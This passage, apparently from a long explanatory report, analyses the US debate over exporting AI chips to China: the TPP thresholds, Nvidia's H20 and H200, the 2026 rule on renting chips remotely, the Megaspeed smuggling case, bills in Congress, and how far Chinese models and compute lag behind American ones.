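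Huang agreed that the United States should have the best chips, the most chips and the first chance to buy them. But he denied that Washington could stop China from building dangerous models. He said that China already had enough chips, and that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute that was abundantly available in China. He also said that China's 7-nanometre chips were about as good as Hopper, the Nvidia generation used to train most of today's models. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, but a country with plenty of electricity can run more of the old ones. Huang wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what nobody should use AI for.

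Huang's second argument was that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and if they build on Nvidia's chips, their models will run best on American hardware wherever people use them. If Nvidia has to leave China, they will write for Huawei's chips instead. Because Chinese companies give many of their models away, buyers in India, Africa or the Middle East would then have a reason to choose Huawei too. Huang compared this to telecoms equipment, where he thinks similar policies drove American companies out of most of the world.

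David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, made a narrower case in July 2025, when the administration let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China. He said the United States should not sell China its best chips and called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). The sales were meant to take customers away from Huawei. He also blamed strict controls for helping Huawei come within two years of American chip design, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*.

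Some supporters go further. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, suggests that controls on general-purpose AI technology may already "have outlived their usefulness". It argues that as Chinese substitutes improve, the controls will hurt China less and American companies more. It still favours keeping narrow controls on key bottlenecks in the supply chain.

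Patel told Huang that he seemed to be contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were much better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies buy from Huawei, but if Nvidia's chips are better, China can still do more with them, and Huang did not really deny this. "And of course we're going to send them compute," he said. "So what?" He thought the benefit to American technology was worth it.

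Nvidia has a great deal of money at stake. Huang said that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune, 2025). *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the company wrote off $5.5 billion of inventory when Washington began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, the ChinaTalk newsletter's response to the interview, argues that among Western technology companies only Nvidia and its American competitor AMD gain from selling AI chips to China.

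### Where they disagree about the facts

Both sides say they want the United States to stay ahead, and much of their disagreement is about how soon the outcome will be settled. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, says the central question is whether full recursive self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or play out gradually. If a decisive advantage is close, compute in the next two or three years matters far more than Nvidia's market share in 2035. If progress is gradual, losing the world's second-largest computing market could be the bigger mistake.

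Nobody has built a system that improves itself without human help, so observation can't settle this yet. Even a large jump in ability might give only a brief advantage in some fields. ChinaTalk, which opposes selling the chips, argues that a lead in cyber weapons would not last long, because defenders could disconnect important systems from the internet and adapt in other ways.

There is better evidence on how fast China can make its own chips, and most of it counts against Huang. He said Huawei had shipped millions of chips in a record year. But RAND calculated that China would need about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Cheap electricity helps only if Chinese factories can make that many. According to a forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output for 2026 would equal 4% of Nvidia's in total processing performance, the measure of chip power in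 the American rules. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said China did not plan to match Nvidia's H200, a previous-generation chip, for another two years.

Whether denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip self-reliance years before the controls. Beijing would therefore have spent the money anyway, but the controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and a new chipmaker needs customers as much as subsidies.

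Rhodium Group estimated the American lead in compute under two policies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud companies, the United States will have five times as much compute as China in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking struggles, and three times as much if it does well. Under strict enforcement, the ratios are 17 and five. Strict enforcement therefore looks better in both cases, provided the policy doesn't affect how well Chinese chipmaking does. If Huang is right that strict enforcement makes the Chinese industry succeed while access keeps it weak, the ratio in 2030 is five under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in the meantime (12 times China's compute in 2027, against seven), but how much that matters depends on whether those years turn out to be decisive.

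The remaining dispute is whether China's dependence on American chips would let the United States win concessions from Beijing by threatening to cut off supplies. Chhabra argues that China's leaders will never accept such dependence, because their stated strategy is to rely less on foreign technology while making other countries rely on China's. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency, though he had an incentive to say so if he wanted the chips. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without stopping Chinese competitors from taking over those markets.

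Huang replied that computing is different from cars because programmers are slow to abandon a system they have learned. The long life of Intel's x86 design for PC processors supports his point. But large developers can switch if they have to. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Buying American chips also doesn't make anyone use American models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* notes that many users of China's open models are Western companies that run them on American chips.

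Washington has also weakened its threat. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to have a substitute ready.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a compromise that August. The United States would sell chips only slightly better than the best China can make in commercial quantities, and would hold China's total compute to 10% of America's. In theory, this would limit Huawei's sales without giving China much extra power. But officials would have to know how much compute China has, including chips it smuggles in or rents abroad. And if the American chip is only slightly better, Beijing would lose little by telling its companies to buy Huawei's instead.

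## What do the chip controls forbid, and how have they changed?

A company needs a licence to sell China a chip that scores above a set level on a measure of how powerful it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, had a general policy of refusing these licences until January 2026. It has used nearly the same measure since it first restricted AI chips in October 2022.

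The bureau has rewritten the rules several times, often because companies had found legal ways to give Chinese customers much of the computing power officials were trying to deny them.

### How officials measure a chip

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses this step to define total processing performance (TPP):

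TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of these multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Their data sheets already include this doubling, so TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length.

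Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so either speed gives the same TPP. If the two TPPs differ, the higher one counts. Data sheets often also list a higher speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but that speed doesn't count toward TPP.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4% above |
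| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 3.3 times |
| H200 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 3.3 times |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | about half |

Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a full licence for China. This threshold equals 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which the A100 slightly exceeds.

The 8-bit speeds confirm these results. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists the H20's 8-bit speed as 296 trillion operations per second, which again gives a TPP of 2,368. For the H100, Tom's Hardware gives 1,980 trillion, or a TPP of 15,840, and the small difference comes from rounding. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it has the same processing speed. It also has more and faster memory, which TPP doesn't measure.

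### How Nvidia designed the H20

Under the October 2022 version, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and very fast links to other chips. Links matter because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 but left the processors at full speed, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The bureau came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

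A year later the bureau dropped link speed from the test. It also worried that Chinese companies would buy larger numbers of weaker chips, so it added lower thresholds that depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres. Newer designs fit more computing into the same area, so density helps to separate a modern chip from an old one with a similar TPP. For data-centre chips going to China, the thresholds are:

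| What the seller needs | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 4,800 or more | any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice and a quicker review | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice and a quicker review | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H20 avoids all four. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023) calculates that a TPP of 2,400 equals 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and the H20 performs 148 trillion. With a TPP below 2,400, it would need a review only if its density reached 3.2, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts its density at 2.9. Nvidia got under both limits by cutting down the H100's processor so that the same area of silicon did far less computing, which lowered its density.

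The rule set no limit on memory, so Nvidia had no reason to cut it. The H20 can move 4.0 terabytes of data a second between memory and processor, compared with 3.35 for the H100. For inference, this speed often matters more than TPP. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at inference, though it has only 15% of the H100's TPP. TechPowerUp reported that the H20's memory also makes it better in practice than Huawei's Ascend 910B, even though the 910B has a TPP of more than 5,000.

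This looked like a minor flaw in 2023, when officials were mainly concerned about training. But developers then began to use inference as part of training, by having a model generate practice data or attempt a problem many times and learn from its best attempts. They also built models that reason at length before answering. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that these changes had made chips like the H20 critical to frontier AI and that the bureau should restrict memory speed too.

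In December 2024, the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, which made it harder for Huawei to build AI chips. The rule did not cover memory already attached to a processor, so Chinese companies could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it. According to IFP, the leak that let Chinese companies stockpile memory came almost six months before the rule.

### Worldwide quotas and their withdrawal

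The October 2023 rule was also meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. It extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. For the first time, it covered sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre was, so sellers had to know who ultimately owned their customers.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published two more rules. One covered foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Huawei had used shell companies to get chips from TSMC, so the bureau told foundries to presume that any advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless the bureau had approved its designer or the foundry could show otherwise.

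The other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers. Many countries would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated with about 50,000 top chips, or 15,800 TPP each, almost exactly the H100's TPP. A government could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which no earlier chip rule had covered.

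Quotas would have limited how many chips any one country could pass on to China, even if inspectors missed every smuggled chip. But they would also have limited friendly countries with no record of smuggling, and industry and American allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

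### From blocking the H20 to licensing the H200

By the spring of 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion. The H20 was still below every TPP threshold, but an older provision forbade selling even chips below those thresholds for use in a large Chinese supercomputer. IFP calculated that the three companies would have had to spread their order over some 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 chips each, to comply. It thought this very unlikely, since AI developers gain a great deal from keeping chips together.

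In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20. It changed its mind in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. The White House had changed its view of whether selling the chip would help or harm the American lead, although the chip's memory was as fast as before.

Trump then approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He declined to allow the B30A, a chip for China from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put his decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would now review applications to export a chip to China case by case if its TPP was below 21,000 and its memory speed was below 6,500 gigabytes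 a second. The bureau thus adopted a limit on memory speed, but in a rule that let China buy better chips.

Sellers have to meet several conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay any American order.
- Shipments to China of each product are no more than half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised users from renting the chips.
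- An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The first condition protects American buyers from shortages, and the laboratory makes it harder to ship a better chip under a false name. The limit on volume is weaker than it looks, because it applies to each product separately and rises as Americans buy more. The House committee on China had wanted to cap China's total computing power at a tenth of America's.

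The bureau kept its policy of refusing exports to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Chinese company could therefore hope to buy H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but not for one in Malaysia, though it could still rent American chips in Malaysia.

### The November 2026 rule

CSET pointed out in 2023 that a Chinese company could not buy restricted chips for a foreign subsidiary, but could use the same chips over the internet by paying a cloud company, including an American one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closed most of this gap. The bureau acknowledged in its press release that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. This was odd for a Commerce Department rule, and it followed reports that the department had been slow to act against a company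 suspected of supplying China.

The new rule restricts chips according to how a data centre uses them. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824). The rule counts data centres together if they are linked and share work. A data centre that already rents out more than this limit to Chinese companies has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise, it risks losing access to future exports.

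This is far too little to train a frontier model. The limit hinders inference less, because a company can answer users' requests from many separate places. A Chinese developer could still rent several hundred chips in each of a number of unconnected data centres. The bureau also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. Data centre operators will have to make sure that customers claiming this exemption are not training language models on the same chips.

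The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. American companies can still supply their own data centres there if the exporter reports the shipments. The bureau threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. It also gave foundries fewer ways to overcome the 2025 presumption when a chip's designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence, or has a parent company from one.

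The bureau formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. Chinese companies now face limits on renting chips to train models, but these rules no longer restrict the export of finished models.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the change. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Blackwell chips, but the January policy on the H200 was still in place. Officials also decide licences under the new rule case by case, so its strictness will depend on what they approve.

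### Megaspeed

Export controls rely heavily on sellers to check their customers. The undisputed facts about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, are enough to show how badly this can go wrong. Chris McGuire, a specialist on China and technology who favours strict controls, recounts the history in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), drawing partly on New York Times reporting.

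In October 2023 the bureau banned unlicensed sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by the executive Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly created Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers, had never run a data centre, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet Alibaba committed to becoming its main customer, lenders and investors provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent the money on chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

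Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which had been a major supplier. Inspur is on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. But the rules did not stop Chinese companies' affiliates from buying AI chips inside the United States.

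In a hypothetical scenario set in November 2026, a scandal leads Nvidia's board to ask its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. He does, but Nvidia later rehires him, and an investor sues the board over it. In the scenario, the Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the bureau. It also reportedly delayed putting the company on the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act.

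On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other organisations in South-East Asia to the Entity List. To list an organisation, the government needs only reasonable cause to believe that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests, not a court verdict. Federal prosecutors have also alleged in an indictment that Megaspeed helped divert sensitive AI technology to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the company denies wrongdoing.

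Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips into China. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for whom his customers sold to. Senators asked him repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number. Without one, nobody can say how much computing power China gained from the diverted chips.

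There are three separate accusations here. If Megaspeed was a Chinese company, suppliers needed licences to sell to it even if every chip stayed in Singapore or Malaysia. If somebody moved chips to China, that was smuggling, whoever owned the company. The third accusation is that Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba over the internet, which many lawyers would have thought legal before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's later claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements contestable. The quick change of owner is suspicious, but a company might also change owners to comply with a new rule. Investigators would have to show who controlled Megaspeed afterwards and what Nvidia knew.

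McGuire sees at least a "massive compliance failure inside Nvidia" and a warning against leaving enforcement to companies. That warning seems right whatever the courts decide, because Nvidia made money on each sale and its own ban on Megaspeed did not bind its customers. Under the November rule, any supplier would need a licence to ship advanced chips to a company like Megaspeed in Singapore, so officials would examine the buyer before the chips left. But they would still have to notice if the buyer's stated owner was false, and the Commerce Department reportedly suspected Megaspeed for months before it acted.

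### Three bills in Congress

The bureau can change its rules whenever a president wants it to, as it did with the H20 chip. Three bills now before Congress would put some restrictions into law and tighten others.

The AI Overwatch Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. China cannot legally buy these chips now, so the bill would mainly prevent Trump from offering them in a trade deal. The ban would not by itself end sales of the H200, a chip from the previous generation.

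The Chip Security Act is meant to curb chip smuggling. As introduced in 2025, it would require exporters to ensure that advanced chips could verify their location, and to tell the government if they learned that a buyer had diverted or tampered with them. One way to verify location is for a server in a known place to send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. IFP thinks this could show which country a chip is in without any new hardware. Location checks would help catch anyone who moved chips from Singapore to China, but they would not reveal that a Chinese company was using chips in another country remotely, or that it secretly owned the data centre housing them.

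According to McGuire, the MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, chipmaking tools that print finer patterns than other deep ultraviolet machines by placing water between the lens and the silicon. Chinese factories depend on them for their 7-nanometre chips. If tools matter more than chips in the long run, as several supporters of the controls believe, this is the most important of the three bills. It is also the hardest for the US to carry out alone, because ASML is Dutch. Washington would need either the Dutch government's cooperation or a rule that covers foreign machines made with American technology. Machines already in China would keep working for as long as their owners could maintain them.

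In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill. This time Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved all three bills shortly before Jensen Huang's hearing, and criticism of Nvidia won the bills more support. House leaders included them in the final text of the 2027 defence bill, released on 8 December 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the text was going to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for a final vote. As of 9 December, Congress expected to pass the bills within days, but none was yet law.

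## How far ahead is the United States, and did the controls do it?

Supporters of the three bills believe the United States has a lead worth protecting and that chip controls help protect it. The size of the lead depends on how it is measured. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The United States has about six times as much compute as Chinese companies can use. Each country is ahead in some aspects of AI use at home and abroad.

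### The lead in models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. From 2023 through 2025, the highest-scoring model was always American, and Chinese models reached the same scores seven months later on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

For 2026, Epoch AI has compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Between January and late May, the open-weight models were behind by an average of four months, or eight points. For instance, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

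Such figures depend heavily on the method. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate eight points would equal about seven months, not four. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. An analyst can compare it with the next American model above or below it, or fit smooth lines to both countries' scores, as the newsletter writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The scores are also uncertain, with Epoch's error range for Kimi K2.6 running from 148 to 159.

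The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December.

CAISI downloads the Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. It uses the results, which show which models solved which tasks, to estimate the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to 10 in 11.

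GLM-5.2 did as well as American models on some tests and much worse on others:

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting flaws in browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

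The maths and science tests have become too easy to show differences between the models. The gap is wide on the software test, which CAISI wrote itself and has not published, so developers could not have trained on it.

This is a good reason to distrust the small percentages often reported in the news. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) put the gap at 2.7% in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had found a record low of 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), published by a state newspaper, put it at about 3%, again the lowest on record. These figures cannot all measure the same thing, and none of them shows how long China would need to catch up.

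Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was the strongest challenge yet to the American lead in models. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at coding the visible parts of websites on Arena, a site that ranks models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded Arena, thought the gap might have shrunk to two or three months, while an unnamed Anthropic executive said that week that it was six to 12 months, both according to Guancha's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

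Government testers found Kimi K3 less capable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to exploit a browser flaw. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

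The British institute estimates that open models are generally four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In December, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported, but it was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on another index.

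### The lead in compute

Published figures for the American lead in compute differ widely, largely because some people count the chips each side makes and others count the chips each side can use.

In the forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output of computing power falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations, which gives the same percentages, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even on these generous assumptions, Huawei falls further behind because Nvidia's total output grows faster. But these figures don't measure the gap between the United States and China, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and both countries have other chip designers.

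Rhodium Group estimates that the compute installed in the United States is about six times all the compute available to Chinese companies. The gap would be much larger if Chinese companies didn't also use American chips, some bought legally, some smuggled and some rented abroad.

Differences between companies can be larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Those two are small compared with Alibaba or ByteDance, but they show that a company can spend relatively little and still build a model that worries US officials.

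### Who uses whose AI

There is less evidence about how widely AI is used. In *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, an opinion article from a Yale management institute, Sonnenfeld, Pensalwar and colleagues (2026) argue that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones. Americans invest more, with Caixin Global putting private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion, but investment is a poor guide to how many offices and factories use AI.

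*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) divides the industry into eight layers and compares China with a group of countries built around the G7. It rates the G7 group dominant in chips, cloud services and applications, and slightly ahead in communications networks. It rates China dominant in raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, and calls AI models a tie. The American position looks strong partly because the comparison includes allies, and the United States could not make its best chips without them.

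China's clearest success abroad is in open-weight models. In July 2026 no Western open model was as capable as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026). A report by the Washington think tank CNAS found that Chinese models were also up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presents the report in Chinese. Sequoia Capital worries in *America’s Open-Model Paradox* that Western developers have come to depend on Chinese models, though it invests in start-ups that would like cheap models.

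This popularity has brought in little money so far. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and Anthropic notes that businesses still use Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones. It also doesn't give Beijing much direct control, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the Chinese government does, though the company would depend on Chinese developers for the next version.

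### Why six times the compute buys only a few months

The difference in compute explains part of the gap. The compute used for leading AI systems has historically doubled about every six months, so a country with a sixth of the compute would be about 15 months behind if nothing else differed (6 × log₂ 6 ≈ 15.5).

Better methods shorten the delay if both countries can use them. Suppose that each year they halve the compute needed for a given ability, and that Chinese developers learn them at once. The compute doublings and better methods together then increase effective compute eightfold each year, so a sixfold gap amounts to about ten months (12 × log 6 ÷ log 8 ≈ 10.3). This is a rough estimate, since the halving is an assumption and no country puts all its chips into one model. But it suggests that six times the compute is unlikely to produce a lead of several years.

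Chinese developers are well placed to learn new methods. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that they employ or can recruit about half of the world's AI researchers, and Caixin Global credits China with 41% of the top research papers. Much of this work is public, and a developer who comes second can skip experiments that others have shown to fail.

They also use less computing power for training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimates are 16 times higher for GPT-5 and about 120 times higher for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, although it labels both speculative. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 147 for Grok and 150 for GPT-5. Z.ai claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown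 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Distillation is the most disputed explanation. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than repeating the trial and error that the stronger model's developer paid for. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

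It is unclear how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. The White House argued in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models look as good as the originals on some tests but are actually worse. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, and gave the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mainly give a model a starting point, and that the big gains come later, when the model is rewarded for solving problems with checkable answers. Developers need their own compute for that later training. The same researcher, whose company also distils other models, thinks that Chinese developers could hire experts to write training data instead, but that distillation is cheaper and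 easier.

A weak result in one field is poor evidence of copying, though The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusations against Moonshot. A model trained to imitate another might well do better on popular tests than on harder, less familiar work. But CAISI found the reverse pattern in GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind in cyber skills and six months behind overall.

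Chinese companies have trained on chips that the controls were meant to deny them. Anthropic lists several cases. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. US officials and press reports say DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, which the rules did not cover until November 2026. Anthropic has an interest in blaming loopholes, because it wants the US government to close them. Even so, the cases are evidence against the view that China no longer needs American chips.

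### Do the controls slow China down?

Executives at leading Chinese developers, who are best placed to know, name a shortage of compute as one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it, according to Anthropic. The White Box's *US-China War Guide for 2026, Part Two* reports that the head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave Chinese companies a "20% or less" chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Executives who want more chips, or more patience from investors, have a reason to complain, while Chinese officials have a reason to persuade Washington that the controls are useless.

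The companies' release plans are more specific evidence. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation, and one source said the new limits on renting chips could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes similar difficulties for Chinese developers in general.

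These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cut-off, which the November rule does not impose. Still, Moonshot would not expect its schedule to double if it could easily replace its rented American chips with Huawei's.

Most of the evidence that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance is about the future. Futurum expects China to be self-sufficient in memory chips, one of its worst bottlenecks, in 2027 or 2028. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips had been closing the gap in processing power and data transfer, but that major bottlenecks remained. China is also trying to get more out of the chips it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power across the country, with a target of more than 300 exaflops (300 billion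 billion operations a second) by 2025.

It is hard to show that the controls caused China's push to build its own chip industry, because Beijing wanted one long before 2022. But the controls could both reduce China's compute now and help its chipmakers later.

The two policies that Rhodium Group compared show how much depends on Chinese chipmaking. The ratios are American compute divided by the compute available to Chinese companies:

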